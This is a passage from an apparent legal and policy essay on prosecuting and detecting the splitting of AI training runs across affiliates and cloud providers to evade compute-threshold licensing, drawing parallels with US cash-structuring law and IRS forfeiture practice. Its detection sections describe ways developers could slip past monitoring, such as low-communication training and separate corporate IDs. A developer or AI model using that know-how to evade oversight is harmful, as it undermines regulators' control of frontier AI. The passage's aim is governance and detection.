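Suppose jurors think it 70 percent likely that a man split his cash mainly to avoid a report. An American jury should acquit him, because 70 percent leaves a reasonable doubt. An Australian jury might well find that conclusion reasonable, and he would then lose because he can't show that avoiding the report probably wasn't his main purpose. Suppose another man certainly wanted to avoid the report but split his cash mainly because he was afraid to carry it all at once. He has a good defense in Australia but may not have one in the United States, because section 5324 doesn't expressly require evasion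 to be the main purpose.

The Australian list would adapt fairly well to AI. A court could look at the compute in each run, the total, the time between runs and how the checkpoint changed hands, and then ask the developer to explain. But honest developers who keep poor records could struggle to prove their reasons years later. The US Constitution also requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so a US legislature that made evasive purpose an element could not simply leave defendants to disprove it. The Australian test therefore seems better suited to a civil rule that treats the participants as one developer, where a mistake would mean some paperwork or a delay for them.

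### Evidence in a training case

Repetition was a large part of the case against MacPherson. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who wasn't thinking about the report would keep a deposit under $10,000 half the time. The chance of 32 such deposits in a row would be 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. This calculation treats the deposits as independent, which would be wrong for a shop that takes in $9,000 every day. Under the same assumptions, the chance that three training runs would all stay under a compute threshold is one in eight, so no jury should convict on the pattern alone.

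Prosecutors would need documents and insiders to prove the purpose of evasion. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) lists whistleblowing and forensic accounting among the countermeasures to hidden training. Rahman also warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

The most direct evidence of purpose would be an internal message. If a director writes "keep each company under 10²⁶ so that nobody needs the license", a jury needs little else. But most messages that mention a threshold are innocent, because a company can't comply with a threshold without watching how close it is. A careful compliance officer would write "We're at 8 × 10²⁵, will the next stage take us over?" It also matters who wrote the message, since a junior engineer's joke about dodging the regulator is poor evidence of why the board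 approved the project.

A run plan is most useful as evidence of purpose when it has changed. In *United States v. Gibbons*, which the Second Circuit cites, a man asked a bank for a single check for more than $52,000. He asked for six checks under $10,000 instead only after the bank told him about the reporting rule. The AI equivalent would be a plan for one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that became three runs by three companies the week after a licensing law passed. Training plans often change for innocent reasons, such as money running short or chips arriving late, so prosecutors would have to show that the law caused this change.

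A run's settings may also help prove purpose. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to a model's weights toward the end of training, so a run that stops while the adjustments are still large looks unfinished. But some developers deliberately stop at that point so that others can continue training the model.

Prosecutors must show that the runs belong together, and model lineage can prove this, but the timing of the handover is better evidence of purpose. If the second company had booked its chips before the first run ended, and received an unpublished checkpoint the night that run ended, the two companies had clearly planned the work together. Joint projects are normal, though, so the plan alone would not prove that they meant to evade the threshold. A company that downloaded public weights six months after their release probably had no plan with anyone. A falsified lineage record would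 be strong evidence of guilt, but a missing one may only mean that a small team kept bad records.

False statements to a cloud provider suggest that the customer was hiding something. The Second Circuit quotes another appeals court's holding that a "design to conceal the structuring activity itself" may show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. But AI companies also keep secrets from competitors, and several of the largest cloud providers build their own AI models. A customer who uses a code name or declines to describe its project may just be protecting a trade secret. Trade secrecy is a much less plausible explanation for a false answer to a question that the law requires the provider to ask.

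A company with no staff, customers or other business looks suspicious if it trains a third of a large model, but corporate groups set up empty subsidiaries for many reasons, such as borrowing against a data center or limiting liability. Investigators would want to know when the company was formed, who paid for the training run, who kept the finished weights, and whether the company had any other reason to exist.

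Totals just under a threshold are weaker evidence of evasion in AI training than in cash deposits. MacPherson made 23 of his 32 deposits in amounts between $9,000 and $9,200, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. But a developer may lawfully train a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold, so honest developers may cluster there. A developer that splits its training to evade the threshold may leave a wide margin because compute estimates are uncertain. In the three-run example, each run is at only 40 percent of the threshold.

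Staying far below a reporting threshold doesn't establish innocence either. In *United States v. Nersesian*, the defendant and his associates turned $117,000 into $1,000 money orders at banks around New York City over a month. He argued that his purchases were well under $10,000. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction for conspiracy because the jury could still ask why he had chosen so many small transactions.

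Extra cost without technical benefit resembles the inconvenience MacPherson put up with. Rahman found that training spread over distant sites generally costs more than training in one place, so a developer that accepts the cost should be able to say what it gained, and often it can. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that several leading labs already train across data centers, and they expect limits on electricity to push more developers to do the same. They also describe volunteer projects that pool computers over the internet to reduce the big companies' dominance. The models from these projects have performed worse than others of similar size, but participants accept this for political reasons unrelated to evading a threshold.

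When companies take turns training a model, cost doesn't show whether they split the training to evade the threshold. Stopping at a checkpoint and resuming elsewhere costs little, so the absence of extra cost doesn't point to innocence.

### Two corporate groups with the same total

Two imaginary corporate groups, Alder and Birch, each train the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example in three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a different affiliate doing each run. A licensing law applies at 10²⁶ FLOP but counts only each company's own computing. It also contains the illustrative clause against dividing a model's training.

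| Evidence | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | One run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the main company | One run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the research company |
| Later runs | Two new subsidiaries take over two-thirds of the plan, a week after the licensing law passes | A coding company adds a run eight months later, and a translation company adds another the next year |
| Staff and money | The same engineers do all three runs on the parent's budget | Each company uses its own staff, budget and data |
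| Checkpoints | Each passes to the next company overnight | Each company releases a product before the next one starts |
| Messages | "Split it three ways and nobody needs a license" | "The combined total is over 10²⁶. Do affiliates count together?" |
| Statements to outsiders | The subsidiaries tell their cloud provider that their projects are unrelated | The translation company publishes the model's full lineage |

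Alder is guilty on any sensible reading. Even without the message, the group would have to explain why it dropped a finished plan a week after the law passed, why two companies with no engineers each needed a training run, and why they lied about it. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but a jury could fairly reject those explanations when considering them together.

Birch has trained a model with the same compute and lineage, and it should not be guilty. Its message shows that someone knew about the threshold and noticed that the group might benefit from how the law counts compute. Taylor also knew about the $10,000 rule. Each company planned its runs around what it wanted to sell, and nothing in the record suggests that the threshold changed any of their decisions. If the legislature wants to require a license for Birch's model, it can pool affiliates' compute without requiring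 proof of purpose.

A small change makes Birch's case much harder. Suppose the research company had planned to do all three runs itself, but the group gave one each to the coding and translation companies because they had better data. The group's lawyer also pointed out that this would keep the research company below the threshold, and the directors were pleased.

### More than one reason

Some cases that appear to involve mixed motives are simple, because the defendant split the money only to avoid a report, and the other motive explains why he wanted to avoid it. In *United States v. Beidler* (OpenJurist), a man admitted dividing cash to avoid the bank's report and said he was worried about small-town gossip. Gibbons said he was hiding money from his ex-wife. Neither explanation helps under current US law, since both men split the cash to prevent a report. Similarly, an AI company that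 divides a model to avoid publishing a safety framework has an evasive purpose, even if its only worry is that the framework would reveal trade secrets.

In the harder Birch case, the group has a reason for dividing the work that is unrelated to the law. A legislature could make the group guilty if evasion was any part of its purpose, if evasion was its main purpose, or if the group would not have divided the work without that purpose. These tests give different results, as some invented figures show.

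Suppose dividing the work saves Birch $20 million, because the other two companies already hold the right data, and avoiding the license is worth another $50 million. Evasion is then one purpose, and probably the main one, but the group would have divided the work for the $20 million alone. Suppose instead that dividing the work brings technical benefits worth $60 million but costs $70 million, and that avoiding the license is worth $15 million. The main purpose is then technical, but without the threshold the group would lose $10 million by dividing the work and presumably wouldn't do it.

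Counting any evasive purpose is too harsh for a criminal law, because a sound business decision would become a crime once a lawyer mentioned in a meeting that it also avoided the threshold. Of the other two tests, whether the developer would have divided the training without the threshold is better for AI, because it punishes only companies whose conduct the threshold changed. Jurors would have to judge something that never happened, but they could use the company's plans from before the law and the way it trained its earlier models as evidence. Australia's "dominant purpose" test is perhaps easier to explain to a jury, but it would excuse the $70 million split.

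Drafters could add the stricter test to the illustrative clause with words such as "and would not otherwise have divided it in that way". Leaving the point open, as section 5324 does, is riskier for AI than for cash, because developers often have good reasons to divide training, while few people have a good reason to visit three banks in one day.

### Legal advice about staying under a threshold

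A company that asks its lawyer how to stay under a threshold has done nothing suspicious. It can safely follow advice to train a smaller model or to leave a wide margin for measurement error.

Whether advice to divide one model among affiliates protects the client depends on what the law requires the client to know. In a footnote in *Ratzlaf*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that relying on a lawyer in good faith might negate the intent to commit the related reporting offenses. By the same logic, a structurer whose lawyer had told him that splitting transactions was legal could not have been convicted under the rule in *Ratzlaf*. Since the 1994 amendment, such advice helps little, because the client still intended to evade the report and was mistaken only about whether that was legal.

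The same would be true under the illustrative clause. If a lawyer honestly but wrongly advises that three affiliates may each train a third of a model to avoid a license, a company that follows the advice still has the purpose the clause forbids. That is another argument for requiring knowledge of the law for a prison sentence. How far the advice protects the company should depend on whether the lawyer had all the facts. If Alder's lawyer mistakenly believed that the two subsidiaries were real businesses, the advice should give Alder little protection.

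Prosecutors usually can't read messages between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, however, a company that uses legal advice as a defense normally has to disclose it, and the law doesn't protect communications that a client uses to further a crime. A company with a careful legal memo may therefore find it hard to decide whether to use it as a defense, because the memo would show its good faith but also that it knew the rule and had thought about how to avoid it.

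### Divided knowledge and deliberate ignorance

In a large AI company, one person may know the legal threshold, another the compute already used, and a third that the affiliate receiving the checkpoint has no employees. Perhaps nobody knows all three. In the Bank of New England case, the trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court upheld that instruction. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by dividing information among its employees.

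Adding up employees' knowledge in this way makes sense for a company's own duty to report, because the company is responsible for organizing itself to comply. It works less well for purpose, because three employees who each know one innocent fact don't have an evasive purpose between them. For the criminal offense, prosecutors should have to show that at least one person with influence over the training understood the plan and meant it to avoid the requirement. They need not always name that person. For example, if Alder's two subsidiaries appeared within a week of the law, somebody must have decided to create them.

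Willful blindness can count as knowledge for managers, as it can for a bank. Suppose the head of Alder's second subsidiary suspects that her company's training run belongs to a larger plan, and tells her engineers not to ask where the checkpoint came from or how much compute it took. She could count as knowingly helping. Her instruction is also evidence of purpose, because a company about to spend millions of dollars training a model would ordinarily want to know what it is starting from.

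Before *Ratzlaf*, one federal appeals court had been willing to convict structurers who recklessly disregarded their legal duties. A similar standard for AI could catch a start-up that carelessly failed to ask about a model it had downloaded. A duty to make reasonable inquiries, with a civil penalty for ignoring it, would be enough for such a start-up.

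## Detecting split training across cloud accounts and providers

Someone has to notice that the pieces of a split training run belong together before anyone can ask why the company split it. When people split cash transactions, a bank usually notices first. US law gives banks several duties that make them more likely to notice, and researchers have proposed similar duties for the cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Seferis and Fist have worked out how a provider or regulator could add up a customer's separate jobs. Most of these ideas are still proposals.

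### How banks notice split deposits

Besides adding up each day's cash, a US bank must, as Egan and Heim describe, identify its customers and the people who ultimately own or control them, judge how risky each customer is, monitor accounts over time, and report suspicious activity to the government.

A schoolteacher who has never deposited more than a few hundred dollars in cash might deposit $9,000 on each of three days to avoid a currency transaction report. If her bank knows her job and deposit history, anyone reviewing a week of her account would see three odd deposits just under the reporting threshold. The bank can then file a suspicious activity report, which depends mainly on its judgment of the customer's behavior.

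The reports go to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that can compare reports from different banks. If the teacher deposits $9,000 at each of three banks, each bank sees only one deposit. FinCEN can connect the deposits only if the banks found them odd enough to report.

This system is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. It also took years to work, because regulators barely enforced the reporting rules until 1985, and banks largely ignored them.

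### Customer checks for cloud computing

Egan and Heim would have cloud providers collect similar information from anyone renting a very large amount of compute. The customer would supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the chips. If it planned to sublet them, the provider could ask to whom. The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as apparent training by a customer who claimed to be running a finished model. Providers would have to report customers who fit a high-risk profile, which might include an unexplained source of funds or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

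They also suggest warnings when a customer's running total reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If one customer did the three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier example at one provider, the provider would get the first warning early in the second run and the next as that run ended, before the total reached 10²⁶.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. They thought that most customers would use either much less compute than the threshold or clearly more, and that anyone spending tens of millions of dollars would normally have to negotiate with the provider's sales staff. That seems right for ordinary customers, but less so if developers stop just below a threshold to avoid needing a license.

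Heim and colleagues examined what providers already record, using published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Names, billing details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
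| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether a job resembles training |
| How busy each chip was | Some do | How much compute the customer actually used |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the customer was training |

A customer that rents 5,000 chips for 60 days, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, can perform about 10²⁵ operations. The customer may have used them to train one model, to train twenty models, or to answer users' questions. The rental records give only an upper limit on the compute used for any single model, and the provider needs the power and traffic data to narrow the estimate.

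Software can sort jobs by these signs. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier reached 95 percent accuracy on AI jobs using ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues doubt it would do as well in a commercial data center, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also think even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if providers report the results to a regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to mislead them.

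### The US rules on cloud customers

The United States still has no general rule that cloud providers must identify their customers. It came closest in January 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring providers to identify foreign customers. An executive order from the last days of President Trump's first term had called for these identity checks, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added a call for reports on foreign customers who train large models. The proposal relied on a law that gives the president emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so it didn't cover American customers.

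According to the National Law Review, the proposal would have required providers and their foreign resellers to run a written identification program and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the Commerce Department restrict some foreigners' access altogether.

A provider would have had to report the training only if it had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness that the training was highly probable, and that the government could infer this awareness from willful blindness. But a provider that saw only a third of a run, without deliberately ignoring signs of the rest, might have had nothing to report.

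The Commerce Department appears never to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The entry is based on a March 2025 copy of the text, and Trump had revoked Biden's order by then.

A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies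 with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule defines "significant" by hardware capacity, with a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak chip speed. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as a single unit, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading chips across several such sites. An operator that wants more chips now has good reason to find out who owns its foreign customers. But the rule doesn't count training compute, and it doesn't require providers to report an American company's training runs.

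### Seferis and Fist's assumptions

Seferis and Fist begin with five assumptions about the cloud industry and its customers:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced models of its time.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can establish which customer is behind each job.
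4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

The second assumption is the safest, since providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. The third looks weaker without a law that requires serious identity checks. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the industry only partly meets the fourth, and they see the main obstacle as political. They say providers could protect privacy by using customer numbers instead of names.

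In the fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to slow secret training rather than prevent all of it. They would count their method as a success if a developer who wanted to escape notice needed three years or more to train a model, because by then other models would have overtaken it. That goal makes sense for a law aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but less so for a ban on models above a certain level of danger, because a model that takes four years to train could be just as dangerous as one that takes four months.

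### Labeling each job

The method first gives every computing job one of three labels: "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer declares that the job is training, it gets the first label. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with fixed limits:

total compute ≥ C

compute ÷ duration ≥ R

traffic speed between machines ≥ B

A job counts as training if it reaches all three limits, potentially training if it reaches one or two, and non-training if it reaches none.

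The limit on total compute, C, has to be much lower than the legal threshold, or the pieces of a split run would get the harmless label. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10²⁴. Each run in the three-run example uses forty times that much compute.

The limit on speed, R, follows from the fifth assumption. To spread 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, or about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, a developer would have to run at about 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the output of roughly 2,600 of the chips in the earlier examples. If R is set at this rate, any faster job gets at least the "potentially training" label, even if it lasts only a day.

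Seferis and Fist would rather label too many workloads as training than too few. They argue that a customer who disguises a training job can add other activity to it but can't remove the computing that training requires. This argument is convincing for total compute but less certain for traffic between machines, because developers have found ways to train with much less traffic.

### Adding the jobs together

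The second stage takes one customer's ID and collects the jobs that might be training. The procedure as printed collects only those labeled "potentially training", but it presumably should include those labeled "training" as well. It then examines every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last. In each period it adds up

- jobs that ran one after another,
- jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and
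- combinations of the two.

For these sums, C is the full legal threshold. The customer is labeled "to-be-inspected" if any sum reaches C or the combined speed reaches R, and "benign" otherwise.

Suppose one company does the three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at three cloud providers, which all report to a central body under the same customer ID. The runs' total compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP halfway through the third run. But if the company uses 10,000 chips, it trains at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, almost four times R, so the method flags it during the first run. A regulator could then ask about the project before the company finishes the model.

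For simultaneous jobs, the method relies on how much data the machines must exchange to train one model. The hypothetical model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. If each site sends a full set of changes for each of two million updates, it sends about two million terabytes. Researchers have cut this kind of traffic by a factor of about 500, which would still leave about 4,000 terabytes per site. Providers meter traffic in and out of their data centers and would probably notice that much.

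Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between them. The experiments they cite were tiny by frontier standards, using four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion weights. Kryś and colleagues report that volunteer projects have trained models of about 10 billion weights. Those models are still far smaller than frontier models, but the trend is unfavorable for the method.

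Seferis and Fist also treat any outside traffic from a training job as suspicious, because a training run normally doesn't need any. That assumption is already out of date for companies that openly train across several data centers.

Seferis and Fist did not run the method on a cloud provider's records or measure how many splits it would miss. Their claim that it detects all the forms of splitting they list, apart from the low-communication case, is a prediction that depends on their five assumptions.

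### Adding too much and too little

The method adds up successive jobs without checking whether anything passed from one to the next. A company that trains ten unrelated models with 10²⁵ FLOP each would reach the 10²⁶ threshold, even though none of the models came near it. Failed experiments count too. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much compute on a whole project as on the final training run. A developer whose finished model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore use 1.6 × 10²⁶ in total and be flagged without having split a training run.

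The method may also add too little, because it starts from a single customer's ID. It is suited to detecting a company that rents from several providers under its own name. But an anti-structuring offense would matter most when several companies split a model's training, and each would normally have its own ID.

Cloud providers could give companies with the same ultimate owner a shared ID. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal rule requiring companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make owners easier to trace. The Treasury exempted American companies from that rule in 2025, so providers would have to collect ownership information themselves. Companies with different owners would still have different IDs, so a regulator would need some other reason to compare their records.

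### How many flagged customers would be innocent

If few customers are evading the law, even a fairly accurate detection system will flag more innocent customers than guilty ones. The numbers in the following example are invented because nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting split training. Ansari found no published rate even for the simpler task of recognizing training from power use.

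Suppose the method checks 1,000 cloud customers, two of whom are splitting a model to avoid a license. It catches both, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 998, or about 50. Only two of the 52 flagged customers are evading the law. The general formula for the share of flagged customers who are evading is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all customers who are evading, d is the chance of flagging an evader, and f is the chance of flagging anyone else. Here p is 0.002, d is 1 and f is 0.05, so the answer is about 4 percent.

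| Invented case, with 1,000 customers | Evaders flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Evaders as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 evaders, 5% false alarms | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 2 evaders, 1% false alarms | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 20 evaders, 5% false alarms | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 2 evaders, 25% false alarms | 2 | 250 | 1% |

The last row may not be too pessimistic, because the speed test alone could flag anyone who trained on about 2,600 chips, and many of those customers might have no model near 10²⁶ operations.

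Seferis and Fist answer that false alarms would be manageable because few companies can pay for frontier training. If the method checked 40 customers, one of them an evader, a 25 percent false-alarm rate would flag about ten innocent customers. A small inspection team could investigate those ten and the evader. Whether the burden is acceptable therefore depends heavily on how many customers the scheme covers, which is a reason to exclude small ones from the start.

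### From a flag to an inquiry

The label "to-be-inspected" is apt because a flag can justify questions but can't establish purpose. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary corporate groups from the earlier example, trained models with the same total compute in runs of the same size. If the method added up affiliates' jobs, it would flag both. But only Alder had split its training to avoid a license, and the evidence was in its plans and messages, which a cloud provider never sees.

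An inquiry could start with questions that an honest developer can answer easily. The regulator might ask which checkpoint each run started from, what happened to the finished weights, and whether the developer had counted the runs together. In the first invented case, suppose the answers clear 45 of the 50 innocent customers and neither of the two evaders. The list shrinks from 52 customers to seven, and the regulator could then reasonably demand internal documents from those seven.

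Starting with a search of the company's offices would be much harder to justify. US judges issue search warrants only on probable cause, and a flag that is wrong 25 times out of 26 would probably not meet that standard by itself. Providers also shouldn't cut off a customer automatically. A developer that loses 10,000 chips mid-run may lose months of work, and most flagged developers would have done nothing wrong.

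Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to explain unusual jobs, as banks ask about unusual transactions, and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. This would keep many innocent customers from being reported. But asking questions also warns the customer, and US banks are barred from telling customers that they have reported them. For AI, asking first seems acceptable when the issue is a missing report, since the government mostly wants the report itself. If a law bans the training, the regulator may need the records secured before the customer knows about the inquiry.

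### Sharing records between providers

Heim and colleagues think a provider could fairly easily detect a run spread across its own data centers, because it can see all the records. A run split across several providers is harder to detect, because each sees only its own records. Providers compete with each other, and some also develop AI models. If they shared records of who is renting how many chips, they could learn a lot about their rivals' plans and coordinate prices.

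Heim and colleagues also expected the small number of large providers to discourage splitting. If a threshold is slightly above today's largest runs and the next generation of models needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to involve more than ten providers to keep each one's share below the threshold. Few developers could arrange that without attracting attention. The argument doesn't apply when a run exceeds the threshold by a smaller amount, as with the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for which three providers would be enough.

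Providers could keep customer information from each other by reporting only to the government. Heim and Egan (2023) recommended this one-way reporting for below-threshold use in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Every six months, providers would report how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sudden rise in medium-sized orders from one country might suggest splitting, or just a growing industry. Regional totals can't identify a company, so the government would mostly use them to decide where to look more closely.

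The same two researchers proposed a more precise check for customers near the threshold, called private set intersection. Two providers compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. If one provider has 300 large customers, another has 200, and four rent from both, each provider learns only those four names. The providers could then report the combined totals for those four customers. The comparison depends on good identity checks because it finds only customers who appear under the same identity on both lists.

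Competition law may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust agencies have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise concerns. Compute records are more commercially sensitive than malware warnings, so providers would probably want similar assurance, or a law, before sharing them. Privacy law also limits what providers may do with personal information they collected for billing. A central body would need strict rules of its own, because its database would reveal the plans of every large AI developer that rents chips.

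Kryś and colleagues doubt that all this will be ready in time, and they think work on customer identification and monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk. Egan co-wrote this 2025 assessment and the more hopeful 2023 proposal for customer checks. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might detect simultaneous splitting from how much data a group of chips exchanges and which addresses it contacts, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. They cite Seferis and Fist for concrete ideas about prevention, and they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt a split.

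### Hardware that nobody rents

A developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider to check on it. Ansari lists this and the problem of totaling compute across several providers as the main gaps in using cloud records. If the rules covered a developer's internal computing, the developer would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem when a cloud provider is a close partner of the developer, since both profit if the model succeeds. For these cases they suggest outside inspections, and perhaps licenses that a provider could lose for false reporting.

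A chip registry would give inspectors a starting point. Sellers and owners would report each sale or transfer of advanced AI chips, so the government would know roughly who had how many. Executive Order 14110 included a narrower version, requiring companies to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that could exceed 10²⁰ FLOP per second and had fast internal connections. That limit was very high. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A cluster a tenth as large could do the same in less than ten months without being reportable.

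A registry, like rental records, shows what an owner could have done. A company with 10,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If it has reported no large training run, it may be hiding one, or it may be using the chips to serve customers. Purchase records can help distinguish these explanations. An inspector might find that two supposedly independent companies bought their chips with money from the same account, or that a firm with no products has signed a contract for 15 megawatts of electricity. Either finding would be worth asking about, though both can have innocent explanations.

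Chip developers could eventually build meters into the hardware to count operations wherever the chips are. Ansari judges that such meters need further research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips.

Whistleblowers can report facts that meters and registries don't record, including why a training run was split. An engineer who moves a checkpoint between two companies knows that their runs are connected, and may have heard why the companies divided the training. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards for reports of violations, as the United States does for money laundering. Congress increased those rewards in 2022. Rewards could also attract false or mistaken reports, so investigators would need to check tips against billing records or checkpoint files before acting.

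California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees from retaliation for reporting their company's violations of the act, but only if they work for a frontier developer. If three affiliates each do a third of the training and none counts as a frontier developer, the act doesn't protect the employees who know about the arrangement. An anti-structuring law should therefore protect anyone who works on a divided training effort, including contractors and cloud company staff, whether or not their employer has duties of its own.

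## How enforcement against cash structuring has worked

US prosecutors have been able to charge people with cash structuring since 1987. In the early 2010s, the Internal Revenue Service also used the offense to seize money from hundreds of bank accounts, usually without charging anyone. Its agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and withdrawals, and most of the account owners had no other known connection to crime.

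### Millions of reports, few convictions

Banks, casinos and other financial businesses filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

Investigators open only a small share of these reports. By the end of fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's online portal to open about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 through 2023. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting those systems as well as the portal, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports in 2023.

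Neither percentage is an exact measure of use. The IRS's system records a report as accessed when an agent loads a page that includes it, even if the agent never reads it. The portal displays some details in its search results but records nothing unless the user opens or downloads the report. The reports can also be valuable even when the percentage is low, since an investigator searching for one suspect has no reason to open reports about everyone else. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies with direct access called the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions, but an estimated 64 percent could have worked about as efficiently with banks' suspicious activity reports instead.

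Convictions for structuring seem to be rare. In July 2026, TRAC, a Syracuse University center that compiles federal enforcement records, listed four convictions under section 5324 for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. It had no figure for prosecutions, and it doesn't explain whether it counts everyone convicted of structuring or only those whose main charge was structuring. A count of main charges would leave out a drug dealer who also structured the proceeds.

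| Figure | What it counts | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| 20.9 million | Currency transaction reports filed | 2023 |
| 5.4% | Share of ten years' reports that agencies opened through FinCEN's portal during those years | 2014–2023 |
| Under 3% | Share of the same reports that agencies opened in one year, through the portal or their own systems | 2023 |
| Over 900,000 a year | Instances of suspected structuring that financial businesses reported | 2019–2023 |
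| About 35 a year | IRS criminal cases that began with a currency transaction report | 2020–2022 |
| 4 | Convictions under section 5324 listed by July | 2026 |

These figures cover different years, so dividing one by another would be misleading. Still, banks suspect structuring far more often than courts convict anyone of it.

### How the IRS took accounts

The government can take structured money through civil forfeiture, a legal process against property instead of its owner, so cases have names like *United States of America v. $500,000 in United States Funds*. The government doesn't have to convict the owner and, under the law at the time, didn't have to show that the money came from crime.

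Typically, a task force of federal, state and local officers searched banks' reports for suspicious transactions. An IRS agent listed the transactions in a sworn statement, and a judge who found probable cause signed a seizure warrant. Agents took the money and then interviewed the owner, often on the same day.

The owner could petition for the return of some of the money, which meant admitting to structuring. The IRS's formula for such petitions began with a penalty of 10 percent of the amount structured. To contest the accusation, the owner could instead file a claim, which required a federal prosecutor to take the case to court. In court, the government had to show only that structuring was more likely than not to have occurred.

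Between fiscal years 2012 and 2015, the IRS used civil forfeiture to seize 1,444 assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS.

The agencies involved had a financial interest in these cases. State and local agencies that took part could ask for up to 80 percent of the forfeited money. By September 2015 the government had kept $57.5 million of what it seized and approved $24.6 million of that for state and local agencies. Some federal prosecutors' offices also encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money soon after spotting a pattern, negotiated a settlement and moved on to the next case.

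### The 2017 audit

TIGTA began its audit after the New York Times reported in October 2014 that the IRS was seizing money without filing criminal complaints. Reason's *Civil Asset Forfeiture* also mentions several lawsuits by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian-leaning law firm.

The auditors started with 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 through 2014 in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture mainly because of structuring. They selected 306 at random, dropped five that didn't belong, and read the available warrant applications, interview notes and court papers. In 23 cases they couldn't determine where the money came from or whether the owner had done anything else illegal.

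Of the other 278 cases, 26 involved an illegal source or some other illegal activity. In the remaining 252, or 91 percent, TIGTA found no evidence of either. Most of the owners in those cases ran businesses that handled a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. The other 231 produced $17.1 million in forfeitures, an average of about $74,000 each.

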